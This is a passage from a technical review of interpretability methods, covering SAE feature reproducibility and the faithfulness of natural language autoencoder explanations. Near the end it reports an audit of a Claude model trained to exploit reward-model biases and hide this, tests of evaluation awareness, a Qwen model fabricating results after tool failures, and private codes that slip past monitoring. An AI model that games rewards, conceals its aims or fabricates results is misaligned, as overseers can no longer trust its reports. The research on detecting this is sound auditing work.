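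The most important features were less reproducible than average in seven of the ten models, including every model in which PC1 held at least 93% of the variance. A feature's importance here is how much worse the model predicts text when that feature is set to zero, a test called ablation. In GPT-2, 47% of all features recurred in another run, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important ones did.

The explanation starts with a freedom in TopK training. Suppose an activation has a component of size $a$ along PC1, whose direction is $v$. An SAE can reproduce this component with one feature that points along $v$. It can also use two features that lean away from $v$ at an angle $\theta$, towards some perpendicular direction $u$ and its opposite:

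$$a\,v=\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(\cos\theta\,v+\sin\theta\,u)+\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(\cos\theta\,v-\sin\theta\,u)$$

The sideways parts cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect either way. TopK training limits the number of active features and penalises error, but it does not penalise large coefficients. Both solutions therefore have the same loss, as long as the budget allows two features. The direction $u$ can be anything perpendicular to $v$, so there are infinitely many solutions, and the random starting weights determine which one a run reaches. If another run's features tilt towards a direction perpendicular to $u$, their cosine with the first run's features has magnitude $\cos^2\theta$. At 80 degrees this is 0.03, so the two runs share no features by the 0.7 criterion.

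Now set one feature of the pair to zero. Half of the component along $v$ disappears, and the remaining feature's sideways part has nothing to cancel it. The squared error is

$$\frac{a^2}{4\cos^2\theta}$$

which is about $8.3a^2$ at 80 degrees. Removing both features leaves an error of only $a^2$, so removing one does eight times as much damage as removing both. An importance ranking will put such features near the top, although most of the damage comes from a sideways error that the ablation itself created.

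Delisle and Tan found features of this kind in all ten models and call them tiles. Each SAE had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the features in use, and at most 2.6% of a model's tiles recurred in another run. Half of the SAEs had no features that pointed mostly along PC1, but in the others these features recurred in every run.

To test whether broken cancellation between features causes the damage, one experiment removed only the part of each top-50 feature's contribution that is perpendicular to PC1, one feature at a time. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but still caused 88% to 100% of the full damage in GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models. If broken cancellation is the cause, removing the parts along PC1 should do more damage than removing the perpendicular parts when all 50 features are removed together, because fewer perpendicular parts are left uncancelled. This happened in Qwen,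 where jointly removing the parts along PC1 raised the prediction loss by 4.4 nats, compared with 2.0 for the perpendicular parts.

The apparent paradox in the ranking also depends on how researchers define importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's value with another positive value it takes elsewhere, instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred, but still only 27.5% of Pythia 1.4B's did. Ignoring the first position when calculating importance raised GPT-2's rate from 5.5% to 70% without changing the SAEs. Much of the problem in GPT-2 therefore comes from zeroing features at a single token.

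### A penalty on the size of the coefficients

Older SAEs add a penalty on the sum of the coefficients to the training loss. Gao and colleagues dropped it in their TopK design because it shrinks every active feature towards zero. But the penalty also stops the SAE from splitting PC1 arbitrarily. The two leaning features' coefficients must add up to $a/\cos\theta$, which is lowest when $\theta$ is zero. At 80 degrees the sum is 5.8 times the coefficient of a single feature along $v$, so the penalty favours the single feature.

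Delisle and Tan added the sparsity penalty back into TopK training on GPT-2. At the highest penalty strength they tried with five seeds, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active features barely changed (64.0 to 63.5), and the unexplained content variance stayed at 13.9%. Older SAEs, which rely on this penalty for sparsity, had recurrence rates of 95% to 100% in all eight models tested. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between runs of the older type than between TopK runs.

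The penalty worked, but only partly in the way the two-feature example suggests. In that example, it should merge the features partly aligned with PC1 into one. In GPT-2, the number of such features instead rose from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE, and 72% of them recurred in other runs. The proof covers only an activation that consists entirely of PC1. In a real activation, a feature can carry both some content and some of PC1, which may explain why so many features were slightly aligned with PC1 and recurred across runs.

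The right penalty strength also depends on the other training settings. The same strength, used in a different ten-seed experiment, produced the inactive SAEs that explained 95.4% of the variance. Starting one feature along PC1, without any penalty, reduced tiling more safely but made reconstruction worse. It raised the share of recurring top-50 features in GPT-2 from 5.5% to 68%, and the unexplained content variance from 14.9% to 16.5%.

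### Training an SAE without PC1

A more direct solution is to keep PC1 away from the SAE. In the bypass that Delisle and Tan propose, the SAE receives

$$x'=(x-\mu)-\big(v_1\cdot(x-\mu)\big)\,v_1$$

and learns to rebuild this remainder. The mean and the exact PC1 component go back in before the reconstruction enters the language model. For an SAE that already exists, they suggest a cheaper alternative, which is to drop every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01 from the importance ranking. This post-hoc exclusion removes between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features from the ranking and leaves the SAE itself unchanged.

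| Model | All features that recur | Top 50, standard | Top 50, bypass | Top 50, post-hoc exclusion | Change in content error with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47% | 5.5% | 73% | 77.5% | −2.2% |
| Pythia 160M | 49% | 13% | 83% | 87% | −1.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 63% | 6% | 92% | 90% | −1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | −4.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48% | 6% | 99.5% | 95% | −33.9% |
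| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 87% | 93.5% | 96% | −1.2% |

Both methods fix the ranking, but only Qwen gets a large improvement in reconstruction. The same goes for predictions. Inserting the SAE's reconstructions into Qwen did 44% less damage with the bypass, and no other model improved by more than 11%. The way the SAEs spend their budget of 64 features probably explains the difference. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen all used about 63 of the 64 on features with some PC1 in them. On ordinary tokens, the figure was only one to three in GPT-2 and Pythia but 27 in Qwen, so removing PC1 freed far more capacity there. (The bypass also stores one extra number per token. Taking away one feature to compensate preserved 99% of the gain in Qwen and 68% to 80% in three other models.)

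With the bypass, the proportion of all features that recur barely changed in most models and stayed between 44% and 68%. PC1 therefore explains why irreproducible features rise to the top of the importance ranking, but not most of the seed dependence that Paulo and Belrose reported.

The corrected rankings are also more useful for changing a model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan picked five features from each top 50 and edited them to switch a sentence's verb between "is" and "are". With the standard ranking, the edits never worked in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen, and editing five features from random sets did no worse. After post-hoc exclusion, the edits worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. In Pythia 160M, they failed with every ranking. In Gemma 2 2B, where tiles never dominated the ranking, they worked about 64% of the time with or without a correction.

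Other tests showed no benefit. Classifiers that used 20 SAE features to recognise sentiment, emotion or news topics were equally accurate with standard and bypass SAEs, to within one percentage point on average. This is expected because PC1 carried almost no information about these tasks. Removing it from the full activation changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

Automated interpretability gave mixed results. In this test, one language model describes a feature in a sentence, and another uses the description to predict where the feature is active. The score is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect prediction. With the bypass, the score for the 100 most important features in GPT-2 rose from 0.47 to 0.73, and scores also improved for Qwen and three Pythia models. Scores fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 for Gemma 2 2B. Llama's tiles are active almost exclusively on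 the start marker, which makes them very easy to describe, so its higher score before the bypass may also result from the dominant direction.

In Qwen, whitening the activations before training reduced the SAE's content error by 39%, about as much as the bypass did, but raised its total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE. Anyone choosing between the whitened and standard SAEs by the usual score would pick the standard one, which has the higher content error. In Gemma 2 2B, whitening did not reduce the content error.

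### Released dictionaries and their preprocessing

PC1 matters much less for many of the published SAEs that most researchers use. Delisle and Tan calculated the ratio of content FVU to total FVU for several public collections. The median was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Llama Scope, Google's Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, so their reported scores are nearly the same as their content scores. The median was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. In an early layer of Gemma 3 1B, for example, an SAE from that collection explained 94% of the total variance and 87% of the content variance. Individual layers can also be well above a collection's median. Gemma Scope's ratio was 1.56 in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B.

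The low ratio for OpenAI's SAEs comes from the preprocessing that Gao and colleagues describe. When Delisle and Tan scored the same GPT-2 SAE on activations at their original lengths, the ratio was 10.9 instead of 1.03. Rescaling makes the score more informative but doesn't necessarily make the SAE better. When Delisle and Tan normalised the activations in the same way in their own training runs and undid the normalisation before scoring, the content error stayed about the same for GPT-2 and rose from 32% to 47% for Qwen.

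Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen 3 8B, had a median ratio of 98.8. Its developers left out extremely long activations during training but did not state the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried several. Excluding activations more than five times the median length removed 0.8% of tokens and lowered the ratio to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers. One middle-layer SAE explained 77% of the variance on all tokens but only 67% after the exclusion, even though it reconstructed the excluded tokens badly. Errors on those tokens raised the content FVU to 20.8 over all tokens, compared with 0.34 after the exclusion.

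Excluding extreme tokens from the evaluation is fair only if users also exclude them when they apply the SAE. An SAE trained without these tokens can be accurate on the other 99% and still damage the model when someone inserts its reconstructions at every position. Researchers should therefore report which tokens their scores cover and whether the scores refer to original or rescaled activations.

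### Chance controls that test for other faults

SAEs can also score well for reasons unrelated to PC1. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports interpretable features in transformers with random weights. These models have learned nothing, so the features can't be evidence of learned computation. A dominant PC1 can't explain them either, because Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held only 4% to 5% of the variance at every layer in untrained versions of Pythia 160M, against 92% in the middle of the trained model. A more likely reason is that an untrained transformer still passes on information about which token it is processing, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe.

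*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. The test used artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance. One of the three, BatchTopK, which applies the feature limit to a whole batch instead of to each token, recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions. The plain TopK design recovered 99.9% of them.

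When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, every design explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The score has a similar bias here even though no single direction dominates these data, because common directions contribute more variance. At the experiment's frequencies, the most common 9% of directions account for roughly 60% of all activity, so an SAE that found only those could explain more than half of the variance.

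On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions in which random values replaced part of what an SAE usually learns. In Gemma 2 2B, a normal SAE explained 85% of the variance. With feature directions fixed at random it explained 58%, and with a fixed random encoder 60%. In a third version, training could adjust the random directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial direction. This version explained 79% and roughly matched normal SAEs on interpretability, on detecting concepts with a single feature, and on editing facts in the model.

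The third baseline is not fully random, because a direction that starts out perpendicular to a useful one can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it and stay within the limit. The baselines with fully fixed parts are a better test of chance, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and factual editing. But they came close on concept detection, where fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as a normal SAE. That score is evidently a poor measure of whether the feature directions are right.

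The 58% score covers all directions together, so PC1's contribution is hard to isolate. Delisle and Tan found that, in a middle layer of the same model, PC1 held 77% of the variance when texts opened with a start marker and 9% when they did not. Also reporting content variance for the random baselines would answer the question.

Random baselines are just as useful for comparing features between seeds. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* scores every measure of agreement against dictionaries of random directions. When computing power was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between two runs' features was still within 1.5% of the random level. The random baseline reveals features that haven't stabilized yet, but it wouldn't identify PC1 as the reason. To do that, researchers have to group features by how closely they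 align with PC1.

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) used a single random permutation to assign each coefficient to a different feature direction, keeping the number of active features and their coefficients unchanged. They then inserted the resulting reconstructions into GPT-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. In all three models, the shuffled reconstructions changed the prediction loss much more than the unshuffled ones did, so reconstruction quality depends on the learned match between coefficients and directions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that a dictionary nobody can interpret would also fail this test.

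Shuffling doesn't separate content from PC1 either, because it also scrambles the features that reconstruct the massive activations. Errors in reconstructing those activations could account for much of the extra loss. One way to separate the two would be to shuffle only the features with almost no PC1 component, then restore the exact PC1 component afterwards.

Chanin (2026) examined six of the scores in SAEBench, the test suite from Karvonen and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of them, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, switch off the features most closely tied to a concept and measure the effect on probes. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as an SAE trained for longer, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. With 50 switched off, Targeted Probe Perturbation averaged 0.094 on one SAE, but two single measurements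 would need to differ by 0.083 to be distinguishable from noise.

These faults are probably unrelated to dominant directions. The SAEs that got worse with training were for Gemma 2 2B, where Delisle and Tan found that important features were more reproducible than average. Spurious Correlation Removal also failed on artificial activations with known features, where better SAEs tended to get lower scores when many features were switched off. These artificial activations contain nothing like a massive activation.

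Chanin also trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, and checked which of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the variants from random variation. Only seven could, and four of those measured reconstruction. So the scores that PC1 inflates most are also among the few precise enough to compare similar SAEs. Calculating them on the content variance would correct the inflation, and should preserve most of that precision when the SAEs all reproduce PC1 almost exactly.

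## Text explanations of activations, tested against constant and mismatched baselines

Someone who reads a fluent explanation from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) next to a high reconstruction score will probably take the score as a sign that the explanation is true. Whether that is reasonable depends on which baselines the explanation outscored.

### From an activation to text and back

Anthropic's NLAs, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, consist of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt in which the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding of a placeholder token. It then writes an explanation of fewer than 500 tokens, usually as four or five short snippets. The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off after the layer that produced the activation. It reads the explanation, its only source of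 information about the input, inside another fixed prompt. A learned linear map plus a constant then turns the reconstructor's state at the last token into the reconstruction.

Unmodified copies produce nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next token. The verbaliser learns to write these lists from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the list. Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser to favour explanations that give a small squared error, while the reconstructor continues to train on the same explanations. A penalty for drifting from the warm-start wording keeps the text readable, but no part of the training checks whether the statements in it are true.

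FVE, measured on activations of length 1, is typically about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

### What the mean baseline rules out

Predicting the mean activation gives an FVE of 0, so an FVE of 0.6 can't come from the component that all activations share. Rescaling each activation vector to length 1 also limits the influence of massive activations.

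The mean baseline does not remove differences between topics, formats or positions in the text. Anthropic's training texts are a broad mix, so an explanation that identified only the topic, format or position could still get part of this score.

The last few tokens of the text can also explain much of the variance. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received the last 12 tokens of the text and no explanation. Its FVE on new documents was 0.64, so an explanation that only quoted those tokens could get a typical NLA score. The explanations from their ordinary NLA did not do this. They repeated only 2.8 consecutive tokens from the text on average, which FVE alone would not have shown.

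Dingeto ran a similar test on Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and got a much lower figure for the original text. It had a floor-normalised cosine of 0.27, compared with 0.84 for explanations fed to the same reconstructor. But that reconstructor was trained on explanations, so ordinary text was an unfamiliar format. Bazzani and Mossing trained theirs on the text it would be given, so I would give their result more weight as an estimate of what quoting can achieve.

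### Mismatched explanations, layer by layer

An independent reproduction on Qwen2.5-7B included the mismatched-pair control. It used an NLA trained at layer 20 to explain activations from all 28 layers without retraining. The activations came from 2,000 texts from sources including Wikipedia, PubMed, GitHub and Reddit. For each activation, the reproduction compared its own explanation with an explanation of another text's activation from the same layer and an explanation of random noise.

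The correct explanations beat a description of noise in all 28 layers. Noise is the easier baseline, because even an explanation that conveys only what activations in that layer generally look like should beat it. The correct explanations also beat mismatched ones in 25 layers, all except layers 0, 1 and 27, at the two ends of the network.

With 2,000 texts, a statistical test can detect a very small advantage, so passing in 25 layers doesn't mean the explanations were informative in all of them. The evidence is better for layers 10 to 25, where FVE was positive and the cosine stayed above 0.50. In those layers, the right activation was also among the 10 nearest to the reconstruction, out of 500, more than 40% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Some transfer between layers is expected because each layer's activation contains a copy of the previous one. Rescaling the activations in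 every layer to layer 20's typical length left the results nearly unchanged, so differences in length don't explain why the outer layers did worse.

### When a constant vector does better

An NLA with a good FVE on web text can be worse than the mean on a narrower set of inputs. Suppose its FVE is 0.75 on a broad corpus with variance $V$, so its average squared error is $0.25V$. Then apply it to prompts that all have the same format and topic, and whose activations vary only a fifth as much. If the error stays the same, the FVE on these prompts is

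$$1-\frac{0.25V}{0.20V}=-0.25$$

In an evaluation on competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B had to answer each problem without writing out any reasoning. The released NLAs explained the activation at the last position before the answer. The baseline was a constant vector, the mean activation over the problems scaled to length 1. Most of Qwen's reconstructions were further from the true activation than this vector was.

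Even among 39 easier problems that Qwen answered correctly, only 10 reconstructions beat the constant. This suggests that the poor results weren't just due to the original problems being too hard for Qwen, leaving nothing for the NLA to describe.

The explanations did depend on the input, since reconstructions were closer to the activation for their own problem than to those for other problems. But when the experimenters changed only the key number in a problem, Qwen's matched and mismatched reconstructions were about equally far from the target activation. So the explanations conveyed something about the kind of problem but almost nothing about its numbers.

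An NLA's reconstructions can have lower error on matched pairs than on mismatched pairs, yet higher error than a constant baseline, if they share a bias. Like added noise, a shared bias raises the error equally for matched and mismatched pairs. The constant doesn't have this bias because it comes from the true activations.

To test this, the experimenters subtracted the average reconstruction from each of Qwen's reconstructions, added the average true activation, and rescaled the result to length 1. More than 75% of the activations were then closer to their reconstructions than to the constant. Estimating the two averages from half the problems worked about as well, so the improvement was not just overfitting.

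The correction uses true activations from the same set of problems, which the explanations do not supply, so it shows where the error is but does not make the original score good. The bias may also lie entirely in the reconstructor. If so, it does not affect someone who reads only the English explanations, and the mismatched baseline is more relevant to that reader than the constant one.

### Picking one activation out of a thousand

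Retrieval is a stricter form of the mismatched test, in which a reconstruction must be closer to the right activation than to any other in a pool. A close relative of the NLA, developed independently for Qwen3-8B, had a reconstruction cosine of only about 0.8, but its reconstructions matched the right activation from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. The right activation was among the five closest in 99.1% of cases.

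These figures are compatible because cosine measures how close a reconstruction gets, while retrieval measures only whether anything else is closer. Centre all the vectors, and suppose a reconstruction recovers a fraction $f$ of the variance. Its cosine with the right activation is about $\sqrt f$. Its cosines with the wrong ones average zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$, where PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions that the activations use. The best of 999 wrong candidates will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so the right one tends to win when

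$$f>\frac{3.2^2}{\mathrm{PR}}\approx\frac{10}{\mathrm{PR}}$$

If the activations effectively use 100 directions, recovering 10% of the variance is enough to retrieve the correct activation from the pool about half the time. Recovering 25% is enough nearly every time, unless the pool contains near-duplicates, so retrieval can be almost perfect while most of the variance is missing.

A high cosine also doesn't guarantee successful retrieval. The constant guess that scores a cosine of about 0.77 in the middle of GPT-2 would pick the right activation from 1,000 only 0.1% of the time. We can't interpret the figure of 0.8 without the average cosine for Qwen3-8B's layer.

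Retrieval can succeed even when the tool's descriptions get details wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the tool described a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. This is specific enough to find the right activation, because few other texts in a random pool would involve a girl giving away countable objects. On arithmetic problems such as 4 × 7, the tool mostly named numbers like 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the answer was. It was leaving out information that the activations contained, since a linear probe on the same activations read the first digit of the answer with 100% accuracy on problems of medium difficulty.

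### Partners that share the topic

To test whether explanations capture more than a text's topic, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, built 658 pairs of texts that are much more alike than random pairs. The texts in each pair share most of their surface features but differ in the answer to some question. For example, one text might say that Alice lent Bob a book, and the other that Bob lent Alice a book. A language model then had to say who lent the book, given only an explanation of one of the two activations.

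The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the correct answer given the right explanation and its probability given the partner's explanation. An explanation that mentions only that somebody lent a book scores 0, because it fits both texts. The average score was roughly 0.6 to 1.1 nats after the warm start and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within the first few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. If the partner's explanation misleads the reader as much as the right one helps, a score of 1.2 nats means the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 77% with the right explanation and 23% with the partner's. At 2.4 nats, the probabilities are 92% and 8%.

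I think this is the strongest evidence that NLA explanations convey more than topic and format. It doesn't depend on the reconstructor, because a separate model read the text. But it only measures whether a reader can extract the answer to one question, which is possible even if most of the explanation is wrong.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto tested individual claims in the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. With centred vectors, the NLA's score of 0.84 is roughly the square root of the fraction of variance recovered, so that fraction is about 0.7, in the middle of Anthropic's FVE range.

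A language model picked out specific claims in the explanations and replaced each with an alternative, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. If this lowered the score by more than 0.05, Dingeto counted the claim as grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depended on it. Only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims were grounded by this standard. With a threshold of 0.02 the figure was 4.2%, and with 0.10 it was 1.6%.

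These percentages are lower bounds. When a control tested for a topic that the activation definitely encoded, it recovered the topic only 28% of the time. Explanations also often repeat themselves, so changing one mention of a fact may leave others in place. The result means only that the reconstruction score provides almost no evidence about whether a particular claim is true, so an ungrounded claim may still be true.

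The results depend heavily on the quality of the edits. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor made valid edits only 68.4% of the time. Most of its invalid edits also rewrote text around the claim, which inflated the apparent share of grounded claims about sevenfold. Gemma 4 12B, the editor used for the reported figures, made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

Larger changes to the explanation do lower the score, as Dingeto's other tests show:

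| Change to the explanation | Floor-normalised score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words (such as "the" and "of") masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

Together, the content words carry nearly all the information, but changing any one of them rarely matters. This may be partly because the activation itself holds little specific detail. Linear probes beat chance by about 6% on specific facts and about 18% on the general gist, where 100% is perfect. A verbaliser can't accurately report details that the activation doesn't hold, but its training still rewards it for writing something that helps convey the gist.

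Dingeto found another failure in small models trained on template stories, where every fact is known. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes. The verbaliser might write "market" for a story set in a forest, and the reconstructor would depend on that word. A mismatched-pair test can't detect these codes because they vary with the input, but replacing the reconstructor with an independently trained one can reveal them. When Dingeto did so, the share of coded claims on which the reconstruction depended fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

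The full-size NLAs show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations, reordering their bullet points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and that the drop didn't grow during training.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared mismatched explanations and single-claim edits directly. The test used 40 chatbot conversations and a released natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's reconstructor turned each candidate explanation into a vector, and the candidate whose vector had the higher cosine similarity with the true activation won.

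The correct explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. Another language model then rewrote each explanation to change a single claim, for example from trademark compliance to copyright compliance. The original beat these versions only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8% based on 35 conversations, which includes chance. The original won between 48% and 51% of the time against six kinds of mechanical word swap, which did not reliably change whether a claim was true. There may be a weak preference for the original meaning, but the sample is too small to be sure.

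The geometry explains why the edits make so little difference. The reconstruction of an original explanation misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. If it were exactly perpendicular, the new error $\theta$ would satisfy

$$\cos\theta=\cos 22^\circ\cos 1.6^\circ$$

which gives about 22.06 degrees. The measured increase for a false claim was also 0.06 degrees, on average. Switching to another conversation's explanation increased the error by 23.86 degrees, about 400 times as much. A light paraphrase that kept every claim the same increased it by 1.78 degrees, so rewording a true explanation did more damage than falsifying it.

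The experiment has a weakness that could make the NLA look worse than it is. Denamganaï assumes that the verbaliser's original explanation is true. But when Lek and colleagues checked the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA on other texts, they judged 92.6% of its claims to be unsupported or contradicted by the source. If the original claim was already wrong, the judge is choosing between two wrong claims, and one would expect a result near 50%. A fairer test would change only claims that the conversation confirms. The judge also had an advantage over human readers because it could compare each candidate with the true activation.

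### Accurate reconstructions from false explanations

An NLA can reach nearly its normal FVE with explanations that are almost entirely false. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the warm start used summaries that Claude had deliberately written to be related to the text but false. FVE after the warm start was 0.33, compared with 0.61 for ordinary summaries. By the end of reinforcement learning, the figures were 0.68 and 0.70. Yet a Claude model that checked the explanations against the text judged only 0.7% of the claims from the falsely initialised NLA plausible. The ordinary NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, while its FVE rose.

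The last token probably accounts for much of this. Even the false summaries usually quoted the end of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. This is consistent with Bazzani and Mossing's finding that the last 12 tokens alone give 0.64. False details may also help if they vary consistently with the text.

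Reinforcement learning removed statements that were the same for every input. When the experimenters ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the verbaliser stopped writing it within 100 training steps. Explanations have a length limit, and a constant sentence takes up space without helping reconstruction. A false sentence that changes with the input can survive because it helps the reconstructor.

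Lek and colleagues found the same trend when they retrained NLAs for three models. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. Lek and colleagues gave their judge only the text before the activation, so it could count a correct statement about the model's prediction of the next text as unsupported.

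They also identify information that the standard reward ignores. For vectors of length 1, the smallest average squared error that any reconstructor can achieve from an explanation $z$ is

$$2-2\,\|\mathbb{E}[h\mid z]\|$$

so an explanation earns credit only through the average of the activations it is compatible with. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out half of them. But the average of left and right is zero, just like the average of all four, so the best possible error is still 2.

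Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and rewards the verbaliser when its text helps remove the noise. Knowing that the activation is horizontal now helps, because the noisy copy makes one of the two directions, left or right, more likely than the other. The table compares Flow-NLA with standard training in the same study.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
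|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

In the classification task, a language model infers properties of the text, such as topic or tense, from the explanation alone. Flow-NLA preserved accuracy on this task while making fewer false claims, though most claims still lacked support. The reason for the improvement is less clear. The four-direction example shows that standard training can fail to reward true information, but not that it rewards false information. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the training runs may have contributed.

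### The case for using the explanations anyway

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic report that explanations make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. They advise looking for themes instead of specifics, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because those were more often true. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim. These findings fit the results on edited claims quite well.

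The causal experiments provide evidence unavailable from reconstruction scores. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers edited the explanation to mention a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. When this addition was strong enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and, about half the time, ended the line with "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, the prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made Claude more likely to give an odd number, and worked better than adding a random vector.

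*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the second experiment shows a causal connection but questions the conclusion that the explanation captured a belief. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so Claude may simply respond as if the prompt had said that even numbers were penalised.

A random vector is also a weak control, for the same reason that noise is a weak baseline for explanations. The evaluation on mathematics problems used a better control, the vector from a different problem's edit. For 65 problems where Gemma's explanation contained an apparent mistake or an irrelevant idea, the experimenters edited it out and added the resulting vector. This corrected 11 answers, while adding the mismatched vector corrected 10, so most of the effect came from disturbing the activation rather than from the specific edit. The rhyme experiment is less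 open to this objection because a random disturbance is unlikely to produce "mouse". Switching between odd and even numbers is a less specific outcome, so that experiment would benefit from a mismatched edit as a control.

NLAs also helped in an audit with a known answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training) and to conceal this. Automated auditors with access to an NLA could find the root cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help.

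The verbaliser in this audit began as a copy of the target, so it already implicitly encoded some information about the secret. Its explanations could in principle mention reward models whatever activation it received. But NLAs trained at a later layer started from the same target, and their explanations didn't mention reward models, so the activation must matter to some extent. Explaining activations from unrelated prompts would measure how often the explanations mention reward models when the activation has nothing to do with them. The source of the information matters for a claim about what the model was computing at that token, but hardly matters to an auditor who only wants a lead to investigate.

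Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a baseline of this kind for a different question, whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. Explanations suggested this suspicion in 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. They treat this 4% rate as the approximate noise floor. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 actual evaluations.

Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations, from November 2026, use facts that the experimenters know but the model can't readily report. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of a blogger, the historical period of a book or the native language of an essay writer, using 32 different wordings of the prompt. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of a few activations than when it read the document. Explanations that only repeated the text would be unlikely to improve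 accuracy in this way. The advantage may disappear for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

Bazzani and Mossing also studied cases where Qwen had made up information after a tool failed. Transcripts without fabrication produced a false alarm only about 1% of the time. But they did not use this test to compare NLA designs, because results varied so much between training runs.

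All of their scores improved during the first 100 steps of training. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the explanations became less useful for identifying a book's period or how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem. They remained about as useful for detecting whether a misleading hint had influenced an answer. A rising FVE is therefore a reasonable sign of progress early in training but a poor one later.

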